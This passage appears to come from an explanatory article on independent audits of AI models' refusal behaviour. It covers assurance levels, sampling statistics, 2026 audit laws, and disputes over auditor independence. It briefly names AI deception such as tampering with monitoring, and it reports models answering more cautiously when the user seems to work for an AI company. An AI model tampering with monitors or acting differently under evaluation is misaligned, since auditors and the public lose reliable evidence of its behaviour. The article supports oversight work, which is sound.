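| AAL-3, high | Years | Full access to models, training data and decisions; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
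| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Inspections of hardware and sites; several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought the two highest levels might be ready in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. One of the first audits they placed at AAL-1 is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

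Outside querying alone can't satisfy any of the four levels. Even AAL-1 requires unreleased information and the ability to turn filters off, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that work at this level wouldn't count as an audit under some standards in other fields. A person who sends prompts to a public product can still produce a sound bound on its failure rate, but should call the work an outside test and not claim an assurance level.

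The levels differ in time, access and methods, but none requires a particular number of prompts or confidence level. An AAL-3 audit could therefore include a poor refusal test of 50 hand-picked prompts, while an outsider with no special access could draw an excellent random sample of 3,000. A report on a refusal audit needs to give both the assurance level and the statistics. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and these organisations would probably gain from more demand for audits.

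### What more access adds to a refusal audit

Usage records let the auditor weight the sampling frame by what people do, as in the bank's audit. Access to the model without its filters lets the auditor study failures that the filters would block. Suppose 3,000 prompts produce no failures in the product and 45 with the filters off. Those 45 failures show which contexts weaken the model's own refusals and whether the failures cluster on a few items, which a run with no failures can't show. But failures that get past a filter may cluster differently, so the auditor can't assume the same correlation for the product.

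Full reasoning traces can reveal that a model mentioned a test before it refused, a detail that summaries often leave out. Auditors can use token scores to calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer, even if that answer is too rare to appear in a sample.

A version guarantee is the company's written promise to keep the model, system prompt and filters fixed during the test and to report later changes. Without one, an outsider may unknowingly test two different systems. Brundage and colleagues note that companies can change filter thresholds, or route some users to a different model at certain times of day, under the same product name. At AAL-2, auditors also check for themselves that the model they tested matches the one the public uses.

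The account an auditor uses can also distort the result. In August 2026, the research nonprofit Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An auditor with a special account should therefore send some of the same prompts from an ordinary one.

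Sending thousands of harmful requests from an ordinary account may break the company's terms of service and get the account suspended. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which are promises or laws that protect good-faith testers from suspension and lawsuits.

If a company can block unfavourable reports, readers see only the good ones, which biases the published statistics much as rerunning a test until it comes out clean would. The auditor needs the right to publish, agreed before the test, and should report any access that the company refused. Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

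### Laws and commitments in late 2026

Most outside testing is still voluntary. In September, executives of six companies signed a document at the White House pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reports. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. According to Krywko, he said evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings.

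The governor of Illinois signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers. From January 2028, the requirement applies to developers with revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the results.

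In these compliance audits, the auditor will check whether the developer has published and followed a safety framework, in which the developer defines the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The framework concerns catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A model that writes phishing emails on request would usually fall outside it. The act doesn't require the auditor to send the model any prompts, so NPR's finding that no law compels developers to admit outside testers still holds.

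California's governor approved SB 813 on September 9. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Organizations that apply propose their own metrics and methods. An earlier version would have had a new commission write standards for the assessments themselves, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Developers don't have to hire a designated organization. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. A separate law on registering AI auditors also passed on September 9, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

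Neither Illinois's audit provisions nor SB 813 sets a sample size, tolerable failure rate or confidence level for refusals or anything else. Illinois refers auditors to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but standards written for auditing invoices assume a complete list of items to sample from, and there is no complete list of possible prompts. The statistical guidance from NIST and the international network isn't binding.

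The European Union relies on a voluntary code of practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must have independent outside evaluators test their models unless the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or they can't find a qualified evaluator. These exemptions could matter a good deal for refusals, since two models with similar benchmark scores may refuse quite differently when the context changes.

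For now, auditors choose their own tolerable failure rate for refusals and have to defend it. They should do both before the test, and a customer who relies on the report may reasonably want a stricter rate.

### Disputes over pay, independence and scope

Outside evaluators disagree about whether companies give them enough freedom. SecureBio said in its assessment of OpenAI's Astra that it had reduced the scope because the testing period was short. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

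Pay is a problem even when it doesn't depend on the result, because the auditor may want to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop huge frauds, as warnings about depending on a few large clients. In other fields, fees from one client start to threaten independence at about 10 to 15 percent of a firm's income. AI auditors may struggle to stay below that level because there are only a few frontier companies to audit. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free access to their products, but it discloses that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of those companies.

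Anthropic's first embedded evaluators come from Accenture, a consulting firm that also has a business partnership with Anthropic to promote its AI tools. NPR found that the companies' press releases didn't mention the possible conflict of interest. Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's request for comment.

Embedding has drawn other criticisms. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, told Krywko that seating auditors among employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, objects to Anthropic's right to redact reports. Amodei answers that the company could remove sensitive or proprietary material but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. That rule is sensible, but somebody other than Anthropic would have to enforce it.

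Even an independent and well-paid auditor may have little effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November, examined 449 evaluation reports and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86 percent, it found no publicly documented company response that was specific, proportionate and linked to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of the problems without saying so, so the share they ignored may be lower. Readers of an audit can't tell whether a company made such a fix, which is a good reason to print the company's response in the report.

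### Three claims from the same result

Suppose an auditor has a list of 20,000 harmful requests, draws 3,000 of them at random, and gives each its own random wording and context. The model answers each prompt once, and two people read every response. They find no failures, but six responses are still garbled after a second try. The model also refuses 18 of 600 requests that it should fulfil.

Reporting only that "the model refuses" gives the reader almost no information, because nearly every commercial model refuses some harmful requests. A reader might take it to mean that the model refuses all of them, in every language and for every user, which no sample could show.

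The claim "It refused in all tests" is false for these data because six responses were unreadable. If the auditor had resent those six prompts until the model refused, the claim would be true, and a reader could believe that the model refused the prompts the auditor sent. But the claim would also be true if the auditor had sent only ten easy prompts and the model had refused them all, and the failure rate could then still be as high as 26 percent. A reader couldn't tell from the claim which of these had happened.

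A bounded claim takes longer to read:

> Between 3 and 14 August 2026, the auditor tested version 4.2 of the model through its public API, with the company's filters on. The auditor chose 3,000 harmful requests at random from a list of 20,000, then drew a wording and context for each from a frame of English and Spanish conversations of up to five turns. Two people labelled every response. They found no failures and six unreadable responses. With 95 percent confidence, the failure rate on this frame was below 0.4 percent if all six count as failures, and below 0.1 percent if none does. The model also refused 3 percent of the 600 legitimate requests tested (95 percent interval: 1.8 to 4.7 percent).

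From this claim, readers can conclude that version 4.2 rarely failed on requests of this kind in August. They can also see that the test didn't cover use in Tamil or unsupervised work with tools. They can't tell from the claim how well the model would hold up against a determined attacker.

Including the six garbled responses quadruples the bound, so leaving them out would make the result look much stronger. The choice of judge matters about as much. If a model had labelled the responses and people had found no missed failures in a random 500 of those it passed, their check would support a bound of only about 0.6 percent.

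A press office will probably shorten the claim. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company publish a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair. A fair summary here might be "no failures in 3,000 sampled English and Spanish requests, six responses unreadable, failure rate probably below 0.4 percent".

### What the report has to disclose

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. For a claim about refusals, readers also need:

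- the plan fixed before the test, including the sampling frame and its weights, the sample sizes, the definition of a failure, the judge and the formula for the bound;
- the model version, system prompt, filters, temperature and dates;
- the judge's measured errors and the number of invalid responses;
- the bound or interval and its confidence level;
- the over-refusal rate, measured in the same contexts;
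- the tolerable failure rate and the date on which the auditor fixed it;
- the access that the auditor asked for and didn't get;
- who paid, any ties between auditor and company, and who could edit or block the report;
- the company's response, and the changes after which the claim no longer holds.

The Illinois act will require some of this. The audit report must include the methodology, the auditor's conflicts of interest and the lead auditor's signature, and the developer must publish a copy within 30 days of receiving it. But the developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and only has to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. A developer could argue that the sampling frame is a security matter and redact it, which would leave the published bound nearly meaningless.

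### How much to publish

Outsiders can't tell whether a test was too easy unless the auditor publishes the prompts. A bound of 0.1 percent on blatant requests, such as "help me steal a car", is much less impressive than the same bound on subtle ones. Other researchers also need the prompts to repeat the test. But a developer can train on published prompts, which makes them unreliable for the next audit, and some requests about weapons contain information that nobody should publish.

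An auditor can publish the frame (the list of contexts tested), the counts and a few retired examples, while keeping the current prompts and the detailed instructions for generating them private. If the developer uses the published frame to train the model to refuse harmful requests in all the listed contexts, users are probably safer. But if the auditor also publishes 3,000 exact prompts, the developer can train the model to refuse those and little else.

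Readers still need some protection against an auditor who chose easy prompts or swapped them after the test. Before the test, the auditor can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file of prompts. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the code to check that the prompts haven't changed. A second auditor, under a duty of confidentiality, can read 100 randomly chosen prompts, judge their difficulty, and relabel the responses.

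Keeping the prompts secret from a hosted model's developer is harder. Brundage and colleagues say that companies should promise not to view, keep or train on test prompts without the auditor's consent. They also suggest adding canaries to the prompt file, which are distinctive text that can later show whether a model was trained on it. Secure hardware can hide the prompts from the company and the model's weights from the auditor, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this only on small systems that were not in real use. Until it works on full products, an auditor needs new prompts for each audit of a hosted model.
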